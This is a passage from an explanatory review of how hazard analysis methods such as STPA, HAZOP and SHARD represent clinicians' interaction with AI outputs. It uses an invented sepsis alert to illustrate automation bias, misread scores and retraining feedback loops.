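# How safety analysis methods model human-AI interaction and feedback loops

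## What a safety analysis must represent when people act on AI outputs

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to search systematically for ways a system could cause harm. In an assurance case, they use evidence to argue that the system has a required property. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Many of their tools were developed more than fifty years ago, when engineers worried mainly about broken parts such as valves and relays. These tools now have to cover systems in which an AI produces a score, diagnosis or recommendation and a person decides what to do about it.

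The terms "loss" and "hazard" recur throughout the field. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a loss as any outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. For example, a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't control. The handbook also warns against confusing hazards with their causes. A distracted operator is a possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who start from such causes easily overlook others that lead to the same dangerous state.

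*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable argument patterns for assurance cases and a process for producing the evidence. It covers the machine-learning component and its integration into a larger system. Deciding how much of that larger system to analyse is difficult. Safety researchers call people, technology, tasks and organisation, considered together, a socio-technical system. In *MDEF-AI*, a conceptual framework for evaluating clinical AI, Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue that patient safety is a property of this whole system, because two models with identical technical performance can lead to different outcomes depending on how clinicians use them.

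### Accurate models in unsafe systems

Many losses now come from interactions among parts that all work as designed, according to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026). One of the handbook's examples is a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the thrust reversers would not deploy because the switches that detect weight on the wheels had not activated. The pilots assumed the reversers would work as they always had and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. No component had failed, but the pilots had acted on a false belief about what the automation was doing.

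A prediction model can contribute to harm even while its predictions stay accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre reserves the treatment for patients who are predicted to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. These patients die even sooner, the survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model still appears accurate when checked after deployment. The paper's formal analysis is deliberately simple, with one yes-or-no treatment and one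 yes-or-no patient feature. Even in this simple case, whether using the model does harm does not depend on its accuracy on historical data.

It also matters how accuracy is measured. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, was running in 731 US hospitals by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. AUROC, the usual summary of accuracy here, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. Yet at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same model in *Patient Versus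 Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They found an AUROC of 0.86 when they judged each patient by the highest score before onset, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. Ward staff see predictions one at a time, so the lower figure is probably closer to the accuracy they experience.

### The sepsis alert

A simpler, invented system, the sepsis alert, makes it easier to see what happens between a model's output and a patient's outcome. A model scores each ward patient's risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. The screen shows the score, a confidence level and a short explanation that lists the measurements behind the score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the nurse gets an alert and examines the patient, and a doctor decides whether to start antibiotics. The developers periodically retrain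 the model on the ward's records.

The loss to prevent is a patient's death or injury. One hazard is that a patient with developing sepsis goes untreated. An analysis confined to the model would trace this hazard only to low scores for sick patients. A fuller analysis may also represent how staff interpret the output and make decisions, what feedback reaches them during use, and what feedback builds up over months.

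### Deciding and interpreting

The nurse and the doctor weigh an alert against how the patient looks, the demands of the rest of the ward and their memory of earlier false alarms. At this point, safety analysts worry most often about automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where clinicians follow wrong advice despite contrary information, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system gave no prompt. With the sepsis alert, a doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing antibiotics because of a false alarm when the test results point away from sepsis. A nurse makes an error of omission by skipping a round of observations because the system has shown no alert.

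*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people do not look at contrary evidence that is within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. An analyst who writes only "doctor accepts false alarm" omits this distinction, even though the remedy depends on it. Putting the laboratory results next to the score may help a doctor who has not looked at them, but will do little for one who has seen them and still follows the score.

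Analysts are more likely to overlook cases where the AI gives no alert. Karraz and Shahin propose the name "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating the absence of an alert as reassurance. A known countermeasure to over-reliance is to make clinicians commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, but when there is no recommendation, there is no point at which to apply it. If the patient then deteriorates, the incident report records a clinician's oversight and does not mention the AI. Karraz and Shahin offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured it, but it implies that analysts should treat "no alert" as one of the system's outputs.

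Staff can also err by dismissing alerts that are right. Some scepticism is reasonable when most alerts are false. At all four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, at least 74% of flagged encounters did not involve sepsis. It is hard to establish how much the staff's response affects patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a cohort in which in-hospital mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. The reviewers rated the study at serious risk of bias because teams may respond faster to patients who are visibly ill, or on shifts with more staff.

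Staff have to work out what an output means before they decide what to do with it, and they can misread it even when they trust the system the right amount. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, the human-oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, lists correct interpretation of a high-risk system's output separately from awareness of automation bias and from the decision to disregard or override the output.

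People can misread a model's scores, confidence levels and explanations. The Epic model's scores run from 0 to 100, and each hospital system had tuned the model on its own past patients. The score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a nurse who moved from one to the other would have to relearn what a 30 means. A doctor may mistake the model's confidence in its output for certainty about the patient, or mistake a list of the measurements that raised the score for a list of what is making the patient ill. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) lists excessive faith in explanations as a mechanism of over-reliance, alongside automation bias.

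### Feedback during use

Feedback during use is information that returns to a person or machine within a task. Leveson and Thomas give an example from a flight simulator at the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals, though the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. The cause was the simulator's software, which did not reproduce the slight downward pitch of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals or better-trained pilots would have left the software fault in place.

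The equivalent cues on the ward are the patient's temperature and blood pressure, the next laboratory result and the next score. Any of them can arrive late or not at all. A doctor who dismisses an alert at the end of a shift may not find out what became of the patient. Attempts to reduce the burden of alerts also change the feedback staff receive. The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences further alerts for eight hours after the first. Such a rule spares staff many interruptions, but it could also hide a later rise in the score from a nurse who had judged the first alert to be false. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, another systematic review, found that studies are inconsistent in how they address who receives an alert, what threshold prompts escalation and whether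 staff can manage the volume.

### Feedback over time

Using an AI system also changes its users' skill, their trust in it, and the data that later versions will learn from. The change in the data can be calculated.

Suppose the sepsis alert flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would develop sepsis if nobody treated them. The model puts their average risk at 30%, which is correct. Staff treat 80% of the flagged patients, including 240 of the 300, and treatment prevents half of the cases it reaches. That is 120 cases, so the records show 180. If the developers retrain the model on these records without accounting for treatment, it will estimate the risk of such patients at 18%:

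0.30 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.18

The records are accurate and the treatment worked. The new figure is a fair estimate of the risk to patients whose carers already have the old model's warnings. But staff will read it as the risk to a patient nobody has treated yet, which is still 30%.

The outcome depends on how staff respond to the lower score. If the alert threshold is 20%, these patients no longer trigger an alert. If nobody treats them, 300 develop sepsis, the next retraining raises the estimate back to 30%, and the cycle repeats. Staff might instead treat patients in proportion to the score, treating 80% at a score of 30% and 48% at a score of 18%. Retraining then moves the estimate from 18% to 22.8%, then to 20.9%, and it settles near 21.4%. At that point staff treat about 57% of the patients and 214 develop sepsis, 34 more than under the original model.

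Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed the general problem, which they call naive updating, in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They assume that a higher score always brings a stronger intervention and that each new model learns only from the latest round of data. Successive scores may then converge on a value that predicts its own effect, or settle into oscillating between two values. They also show that a better fitting procedure can produce a model that performs worse in use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, reports that retraining on the full historical record is more robust than updating on recent data alone. In the worked example, pooling 1,000 patients from before the alert with the 1,000 treated under it gives an estimate of 24%, which halves the error.

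The estimate can also drift upwards. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) distinguishes self-negating loops, in which people act to prevent the predicted outcome, from self-fulfilling ones, in which acting on the prediction brings the outcome about. Its example of a self-fulfilling loop is a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites earlier work in which users relied too heavily on a model's predictions, and retraining on the resulting data raised the model's false positive rate. This could happen with the sepsis alert if doctors began to write "sepsis" in the notes because the alert had fired. To predict which way the model will drift, an analyst therefore needs an account of how staff decide.

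Ordinary monitoring can make matters worse. A hospital that compares a predicted risk of 30% with an observed rate of 18% may wrongly conclude that the model overestimates risk, and adjust it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model selects high-risk patients for a treatment that nobody received before, a fall in its ability to tell cases from non-cases indicates that using it helped patients. In their setting, a model whose predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes.

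An analyst who studies a single shift on the ward will not see this feedback loop. One remedy for the loop is to keep a hold-out group of patients whose doctors do not see the score, which provides fresh data on care without it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires such data. However, patients in the hold-out group miss any benefit the score brings. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, in the collection *AI Act Documents*, also addresses the loop by requiring developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

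### A published ranking of the methods

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, July 2026) directly compares how well existing methods represent all this. Besides AMLAS, it covers HAZOP, SHARD, SMART and STPA. In HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) and the related SHARD, analysts apply guide words such as "late" or "omission" to each part of a design. SMART is a toolset for analysing the clinical risks of health software. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the handbook's method, analysts model a system as loops of control and feedback.

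| Approach | Primary focus | How explicitly it models human-AI interaction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Assurance of machine-learning properties | Minimal | Concentrates on properties such as robustness and interpretability |
| HAZOP / SHARD | Finding hazards with guide words | Moderate | No explicit model of feedback loops, trust calibration or how users interpret explanations |
| SMART | Clinical risk modelling | Moderate | Limited support for modelling clinicians' reasoning and AI explanations |
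| STPA | Control structure and unsafe interactions | Explicit | Models feedback, human decisions and socio-technical interactions |

The ranking is plausible but weakly supported. Hagiwara and colleagues had chosen STPA for their own study, and they use the table to help justify that choice. They give no scoring procedure and explain only, in the caption, that the three words stand for increasing explicitness. For AMLAS, they cite a survey of the machine-learning life cycle by Ashmore and colleagues, but not the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues.

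A single scale also hides differences that matter to a hospital choosing a method. The reasons in the last column mention decisions, explanations and feedback, but none mentions retraining, and the STPA study in the same paper excludes data quality. STPA's "explicit" rating could be right for what happens at the bedside, even if the method does nothing to lead an analyst to the fall from 30% to 18%. An explicit model also doesn't guarantee a better analysis. A HAZOP team that includes an experienced ward nurse might think of the silent screen without any prompt, while an STPA team might draw a box for the nurse in its diagram but write nothing useful in it.

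## STPA: the person as a controller with beliefs and feedback

A theory about why accidents happen determines what an STPA team should write in the nurse's box. Most older methods of hazard analysis assume that one failure causes the next until somebody gets hurt. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts under pressure and the fragments hit a worker. Engineers using these methods try to make each event less likely or put barriers between events. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the parts of a system behave the same together as they do separately, and if no feedback loops connect them. Neither condition holds on a ward where staff react to a model's scores and developers then retrain the model on the results.

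STPA builds on a different accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson developed at MIT. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. People, software and organisations act on a process to keep it within safe limits, and accidents happen when their control is inadequate, whether or not anything breaks. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, had to shut down its descent engines the moment it landed. Its legs gave off false signals as they unfolded, the software registered these as a touchdown, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that the legs produced such signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly, to include mechanical interlocks, training courses, insurance premiums and laws.

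### The control loop

The basic unit of an STPA diagram is a loop between a controller and a process. A control action is something the controller does to the process, such as ordering a drug. Feedback is information the controller gets back about the process, such as a blood pressure reading. The process model is what the controller believes about the process, and the control algorithm is how it chooses actions based on those beliefs. In software, the process model is stored values and the control algorithm is code, while for a person Leveson and Thomas call them a mental model and decision-making rules.

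*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025), a master's thesis at MIT, draws a control loop for a physician and a patient. The physician is the controller, and treatment is the control action. The physician's mental model depends on training, earlier diagnoses, and feedback from examinations, test results, health records and what the patient says. An AI's score would be another piece of feedback.

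Analysts usually draw control actions as arrows pointing down and feedback as arrows pointing up, so a controller with more authority sits higher on the page. An arrow does not mean that the control action will be followed, since a doctor, for example, can give an order that nobody carries out.

The AI is harder to place. Leveson and Thomas point out that a signal can trigger a response without being a control action, as when a high temperature reading makes a controller turn on a fan. Control also requires a goal and some authority. They give the example of the collision-avoidance system on airliners. Pilots choose its settings but must follow its instructions, so in some respects it controls them. By this test, the sepsis alert is a control action on the nurse if hospital policy requires nurses to examine every flagged patient. It is only feedback for the doctor, who is free to disregard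 the score. Leveson and Thomas say that misclassifying a signal seldom matters much, because an analyst who overlooks a missing control action will find the same problem as missing feedback.

### The four steps on the ward

The first step is to list losses and hazards. Besides untreated sepsis, the ward's hazards include patients receiving unnecessary antibiotics, which can cause side effects and delay the right diagnosis. A downward drift in the model's scores describes only one part of the system, so it does not belong on the list and can enter the analysis only later, as a cause.

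Harrington reports that physicians objected to the hazard "patients receive insufficient care" because it might cover someone who dies of a disease with no known treatment. The analysts changed it to care below the acceptable standard. They could then invert each hazard to get a constraint. On the sepsis ward, one constraint is that patients with developing sepsis must receive treatment in time.

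In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, which joins the loops. The patient is at the bottom, with the nurse above the patient and the doctor above the nurse. The nurse examines the patient, gives drugs and sees how the patient responds. The doctor gives orders to the nurse, hears the nurse's reports and examines the patient directly. The model is level with the doctor. It receives the patient's measurements from the ward's records, sends alerts down to the nurse, and passes its score, confidence level and explanation across to the doctor.

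Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback each controller needs from that controller's responsibilities. The doctor is responsible for starting antibiotics in time, so the doctor must know whether the patient is developing sepsis. This requires an examination, laboratory results and perhaps the score. The doctor is also responsible for overruling the model when it is wrong, and so needs some idea of whether the score is reliable for this patient, which depends on whether any measurements are missing or out of date. If the screen lists the measurements but not their age, the analyst has found a gap in the design before considering human error.

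The third step is to find unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas list four types and illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes.

| How the control action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The controller does not brake after landing |
| The controller gives it | The controller brakes during a normal takeoff |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller starts braking too long after touchdown |
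| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The controller stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

They describe the four types as provably complete, and count braking too weakly or in the wrong direction as variants of giving the action. Each entry in an analysis must name the controller, the action, the type, the context that makes it unsafe and the hazard it leads to. Three entries for the sepsis alert could read:

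- The doctor does not order antibiotics when the patient is developing sepsis, so the sepsis goes untreated.
- The doctor orders antibiotics when the patient's fever has a cause other than infection, so the patient receives drugs they do not need.
- The model does not alert the nurse when the patient is developing sepsis, so the sepsis goes untreated.

The context has to be the patient's true condition. An analyst who wrote "the doctor does not order antibiotics because the patient seems stable" would mix the unsafe action with one of its causes, and might not look for others. The missing alert stays on the list even if nurses make regular rounds, because STPA is a worst-case method and analysts cannot assume that a safeguard will work. Under the first row of the table, they must also consider a screen that shows no alert, which Karraz and Shahin suspect hospitals overlook.

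The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. A physical controller may break down, the control algorithm may be flawed, or another controller may have passed on an unsafe instruction. The process model may also be wrong, either because feedback was false, late or nonexistent, or because the controller misread or ignored correct feedback.

Suppose a patient is developing sepsis, and retraining has lowered the score for such patients from 30% to 18%, as in the earlier example. The doctor takes 18% to be the risk without treatment, believes the patient can safely wait until morning, and does not order antibiotics.

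Leveson and Thomas also require analysts to explain why the information misled the controller. In their example, an aircraft's wheels have locked while it slides along the runway, and a sensor correctly reports zero wheel speed. A controller that takes this to mean the aircraft has stopped will make a mistake. The 18% is misleading in the same way, because it already reflects treatment. The explanation therefore traces the doctor's belief back to the developers. Leveson and Thomas also warn against listing single causes such as "misread score", since analysts who do so can miss how causes combine. In this case, the retraining would do less harm if doctors knew what the new number meant.

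The handbook's list of causes also includes missing feedback, which Leveson and Thomas say is a particular problem if the controller assumes a default value in its place. A nurse who takes the absence of an alert to mean that the patient is well is making this kind of assumption.

Harrington describes a newer procedure by Thomas in which analysts write four broad scenarios for every unsafe control action and then fill in the details. For the untreated patient, the four scenarios would be that the doctor has the right information but doesn't order antibiotics, the doctor has inadequate information, the order never reaches the nurse, or the patient receives the drug but it has no effect.

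### Extensions for human controllers

An analyst needs some knowledge of how people read numbers to write the scenario of the misread score, and basic STPA provides little of it. Leveson and Thomas analyse a flight crew with the same table as a brake controller, and present this as an advantage because it makes people easy to include. An appendix adds prompts about human controllers, including distraction, over-reliance on automation, and automation that fails so gradually that nobody notices until late. It also separates a person's beliefs about the automation from their beliefs about the process, the environment and other controllers, so an analysis can show that the doctor judged the patient correctly but misunderstood the model. Leveson and Thomas call their list of prompts far from exhaustive and recommend consulting an expert in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and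 limits affect their use of technology.

Two earlier MIT theses had tried to supply more guidance. Thornberry's 2014 thesis, *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, added two categories of cause to the three that analysts then used for people. The first, flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, would cover the doctor's misreading. The second is inappropriate affordance of action. An affordance is an action that an object or screen allows a person to take, so this category might cover an alert that a nurse can dismiss by accident with one tap. Thornberry applied the categories to an airspace manoeuvre that an earlier STPA had covered, and found further causes and some new unsafe control actions.

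Three years later, France wrote in *Engineering for humans* that there was still no widely accepted, easy-to-use way to examine human behaviour with STPA. France wanted analysts to understand why an unsafe action could seem right to the person at the time. The resulting method separates how people update their process model from how they choose an action. Analysts ask how the person chose the action, what the person believed about the system, and how those beliefs formed.

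*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides from an MIT and General Motors project to which France contributed, shows the reason for the separation most clearly. A car is parking itself, its computer does not react to an obstacle, and the driver does not brake. The driver may believe that the parking system is on when it has switched itself off. The analyst then looks at how that belief arose. The driver may not have noticed the change, or may have noticed a signal and not understood it. Alternatively, the driver may know that the system is on and that the computer has not reacted to the obstacle. This driver might still be waiting for the computer to act, might try to turn the system off instead of braking, or might not know that the brake pedal works during automatic parking. A clearer warning about the obstacle would not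 help in any of these last three cases, because the driver already knows the obstacle is there.

The same applies to the untreated patient on the ward. A doctor who reads the score of 18% as the risk without treatment has a false belief, which a better label could correct. Another doctor may correctly judge that risk to be 30% and still wait, because the hospital is trying to reduce antibiotic use or a test result is due in an hour. In the second case, the analyst has to look at the doctor's goals and alternatives.

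Green and colleagues also distinguish a driver who believes there is no pedestrian behind the car from one who knows that they do not know whether there is one. The second driver may stop to check. This distinction suggests a design aim for the silent screen that the handbook's general prompts do not give. When the model has too little data to score a patient, the nurse should see a message about the lack of data instead of the blank space shown for a low-risk patient.

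The parking project compared four versions of the system, ranging from one in which the computer only steered to one in which it also braked, changed gear, accelerated and watched for obstacles. Between the least and most automated versions, the number of possible unsafe control actions by the computer rose from 5 to 28, while the number by the driver rose from 42 to 44. The counts don't measure how often these actions would occur. Still, giving the computer more tasks left the analysts with no less to examine in the driver's role. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, later applied the method to how the pilots of Air France 447 controlled the aircraft's pitch as they tried to recover from a stall.

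### Is the model of the person too thin?

France's method still resembles an engineer's diagram of a machine, with inputs, a stored model and a step that selects the output. In *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021) say the STPA handbook gives little guidance on modelling human perception and action. They value France's extension because engineers can use it, but object that people do not control things by running an internal algorithm, a point they say France had accepted. People try something, see what happens and adjust. Their tiredness, goals and surroundings affect what they notice.

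Phillips and colleagues studied a busy Dutch port where managers put up road signs to divert lorries to a holding area when a container terminal closes. Many drivers ignore the signs and head for the closed terminal. Using STPA, the team identified 92 unsafe control actions. France's questions helped them write more than 400 scenarios to explain these actions, including one in which the driver does not notice the diversion. They then designed 29 countermeasures.

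They then reanalyzed the case of the driver who heads for a closed terminal, using prompts from a psychological approach called meaning processing. The prompts cover what the person is trying to achieve, how they picture the situation, and what their surroundings allow them to do. The new answers covered motives in more detail. A driver with a deadline might go to the terminal to check whether it was open, especially if the signs had been wrong before. The managers would then need to convince drivers that the holding area was the quickest way in once the terminal reopened.

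This is useful advice, but weak evidence for the new prompts. The team tried the prompts on only one unsafe control action, which it had already analysed, so a second look without them might have produced some of the same ideas. France's prompts already cover habit and conflicting goals. The interviews for the STPA were with two representatives of port management, and the team relied on its own understanding of the drivers' situation. It still planned to interview people who make decisions in the system. Interviewing a few lorry drivers may well improve the analysis more than either set of prompts.

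Harrington is more concerned about who does the analysis. Few engineers have much training in human factors, and Harrington argues that STPA analysts without it may miss unsafe interactions between people and technology. The thesis therefore adapts the controller model to fit people. A machine responds according to its mode, such as "emergency" or "tutorial" on a defibrillator. For a person, Harrington replaces the mode with the person's current goal. The adapted model also allows for limited attention, since people cannot take in all the information they receive.

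From this model Harrington derives 113 scenario archetypes, which are sentences with blanks for the controller, the action and the input. In one, the controller takes an input as a direct indication of the system's state when it measures something else. With the blanks filled in, this describes the doctor who takes 18% for the risk without treatment. In another, the controller thinks that several inputs come from independent sources when they are related. A doctor might make this mistake by treating the model's explanation as confirmation of its score, although the same model produces both from the same measurements. An analyst who had never thought about either problem could find it by working through the list, provided somebody on the team knew how the model worked.

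Harrington tested the archetypes on the US system for regulating home diagnostic tests. An earlier study had found six scenarios in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acts too late against the maker of a faulty test. Using the archetypes, Harrington found 11 more. In one, people share tricks for getting the result they want from a test, and the FDA has no feedback about how people use the test.

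Harrington acknowledges that this comparison was not a rigorous validation. Nobody checked how many new scenarios a second attempt would have produced without the archetypes. Harrington also has a degree in engineering psychology and had help from subject experts, so the test cannot show that the list works for engineers who lack such training. Harrington also recognises that the volume of prompts could overwhelm analysts, and proposes a tool to select the relevant ones. If Phillips and colleagues had applied all 113 archetypes to each of their 92 unsafe control actions, they would have had 10,396 prompts to consider.

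### Feedback over months

STPA can describe the retraining of the sepsis alert. The developers are a controller, their control action is to release a retrained model, and their feedback is the ward's records. Releasing the model is unsafe if its training did not account for the treatment that the old model prompted. The developers might release such a model because they believe that the recorded rate of sepsis is the risk without treatment. The same diagram can include the hospital managers who set the alert threshold and the regulators who decide what monitoring to require. Leveson and Thomas provide an example for regulated industries that covers both system development and operation.

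Loops like this already appear in work on healthcare. Harrington describes an insurer that stopped paying for the extra care patients needed after adverse events in hospital, to give the hospital a reason to prevent them. To make up for the lost income, the hospital took in more patients without adding staff or equipment, and its rate of adverse events rose.

But an analyst can complete all four steps without including the developers in the control structure, because Leveson and Thomas let the analyst set the system boundary. They recommend including whatever the designers have some control over, and say that one controller, one control action and one process are enough to start looking for unsafe control actions. A hospital that buys its model from a company could easily decide that retraining is the company's responsibility and leave the developers out.

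Some of the prompts concern change over time. Leveson and Thomas include control algorithms that become inadequate through change or degradation. Harrington's archetypes include a person who gradually comes to rely on one input, and another who stops verifying an input because errors are rare. These could lead an analyst to consider growing trust in the alert, and perhaps fading skills. The fall from 30% to 18% is harder to find because nothing has visibly degraded. An analyst who starts from the doctor's misread score will find it only by continuing to ask why the number was misleading, even when the explanation lies outside the ward.

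The diagram also contains no rates. Leveson and Thomas state that a control structure is not an executable or simulation model, although they say that analysts can use STPA's results to build one. In the worked example, staff treat 80% of flagged patients. If they treated only 10%, retraining would hardly move the estimate:

0.30 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.285

With an alert threshold of 20%, a score of 28.5% would still trigger an alert for these patients, but a score of 18% would not. The control structure is the same in both cases. STPA can therefore help a hospital see that retraining might cause harm, but the hospital needs a calculation like the one by Liley and colleagues to find out whether the scores will settle, oscillate or barely change.

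### What the analyst has to supply

When the control structure includes a nurse or doctor as a controller, STPA requires the analyst to consider what happens if that person acts wrongly or fails to act, and to explain why they might. The standard causes include missing feedback and false beliefs, so the method covers decisions and feedback during use. It also covers misinterpretation, but the handbook does little more than list it as a cause. The rules do not specify that doctors may confuse the risk under treatment with the risk without it, and they do not require the analyst to include the developers in the diagram.

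Two teams could therefore follow the same rules and write quite different scenarios. Leveson and Thomas tell readers not to use the appendix on human controllers as a checklist, and say that it has helped to involve experts on a system's design and operation in writing scenarios. For the sepsis alert, that would mean inviting a nurse who has worked with the alerts at night and a developer who knows what the model learns from.

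## HAZOP, SHARD and SMART: the person in a list of deviations and barriers

In HAZOP, engineers, operators and other specialists meet to work through a design piece by piece. Chemical engineers devised the method for plants made of pipes, tanks and valves. The team divides the design into nodes, such as the pipe between a tank and a reactor, and states what should happen at each one. It then applies guide words to the node's parameters, such as temperature or flow. "More" applied to temperature suggests overheating, and "reverse" applied to flow suggests liquid running backwards. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) lists eleven classical guide words, including "no", "less", "part of", "early" and "late".

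For each deviation that could plausibly occur, the team records causes, consequences, safeguards and any design changes it wants. Suppose a pump sends coolant to a reactor and the team considers "no flow". The pump may have failed, or an operator may have closed the wrong valve. The reactor would overheat, but an alarm would warn the operator to shut the reactor down. The operator appears in this entry twice, as a possible cause and as part of the safeguard. But the team has not considered how the operator might misunderstand the alarm, because nothing in the plant diagram prompted it to.

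Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, points out that a whole HAZOP study relies on the choice of parameters, and that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field. Adding more parameters or guide words soon makes the number of combinations unmanageable.

### SHARD on the ward

McDermid and colleagues developed SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) in the 1990s for computer systems, where information flows instead of liquid. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* lists SHARD's guide words as omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. Here is how a team might apply them to two flows in the sepsis alert.

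| Flow | Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reaches nurse | Omission | No alert appears for a patient with developing sepsis | Network fault | Nurse does not examine the patient |
| | Commission | An alert appears for a patient without sepsis | Score too high | Nurse makes a needless examination |
| | Early | The alert appears before the laboratory results are in | Model scores incomplete data | Nurse finds no clear signs and moves on |
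| | Late | The alert appears hours after the patient's condition changed | Staff entered measurements late | Treatment starts late |
| | Incorrect | The screen shows another patient's score | Mixed-up records | Staff treat the wrong patient |
| Doctor interprets score | Omission | Doctor ignores the score | Many earlier false alarms | Sepsis goes untreated |
| | Commission | Doctor reads a blank screen as a low score | Screen looks the same when data are missing | Sepsis goes untreated |
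| | Early | Doctor reaches a conclusion before examining the patient | Heavy workload | Doctor overlooks contrary signs |
| | Late | Doctor first considers the score hours after it rose | Doctor busy elsewhere | Treatment starts late |
| | Incorrect | Doctor takes 18% for the risk without treatment | Nobody explained what the retrained model predicts | Doctor waits until morning |

SHARD suits the flow from the model to the nurse. Molloy and McDermid note that its developers implicitly assumed simple data, such as single numbers, and a risk score is a single number. But the retrained model's score of 18% can reach the ward on time and for the right patient, so a team checking the delivery of scores would have no reason to enter it under "incorrect". The team would record the doctor's mistake only if it had made interpretation a node. Engineers working from a diagram of the software would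 probably stop at the screen, where the data flow ends.

Even the full table does not show how one deviation leads to another. If the model raises false alarms week after week, doctors may start to ignore it. The table lists the false alarm and the ignored score in separate rows, and the only effect it gives for a false alarm is a needless examination. A team that rated false alarms a nuisance on that basis would overlook their more serious effect. The team could add a flow for the ward records that reach the developers and note that those records reflect treatment, but someone would still have to work out how retraining on them affects later scores and treatment.

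A team can link rows by hand. In their analysis of a collision warning for cars, Molloy and McDermid list an error in the measured speed of the vehicle ahead as a cause of a late warning. They are less consistent about the driver. They note in several rows that early warnings may frustrate drivers, but in the row for the early warning itself, the driver responds in time and the consequence column is blank. In another row, a driver who gets too many false warnings loses trust and ignores the system. Together, these rows suggest that early warnings could lead a driver to ignore a later one that matters, but no row includes that consequence.

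### Making people part of the design

Guiochet takes the parameters from UML, a set of standard diagrams that software engineers use to describe systems. In this method, HAZOP-UML, analysts draw what the person and the robot do together and apply guide words to the parts of the drawing. These include the messages that pass between the two, whether by touch, voice, gesture or control panel, and the conditions that must hold before, during and after a task.

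One of Guiochet's examples is a robotic walker that helps frail patients stand up, walk and sit down. Before a patient stands, the robot must be in front of them. If the guide word "no" is applied to this condition, the deviation is that the patient tries to stand when the robot is not in front of them, and may fall. The standing-up task has nine such conditions, and Guiochet provides six guide words for each, which makes 54 possible deviations.

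HAZOP-UML could also cover the misread score. An analyst might write, as a condition for using the sepsis alert, that the score gives the patient's risk without treatment. Guiochet's guide word "other than" covers a condition that someone or something judges true when it is false, which is the doctor's mistake after retraining. However, the analyst has to write the assumption down first, and people seldom list assumptions they have never thought to question.

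Guiochet reports results from three robot projects, each with one main analyst.

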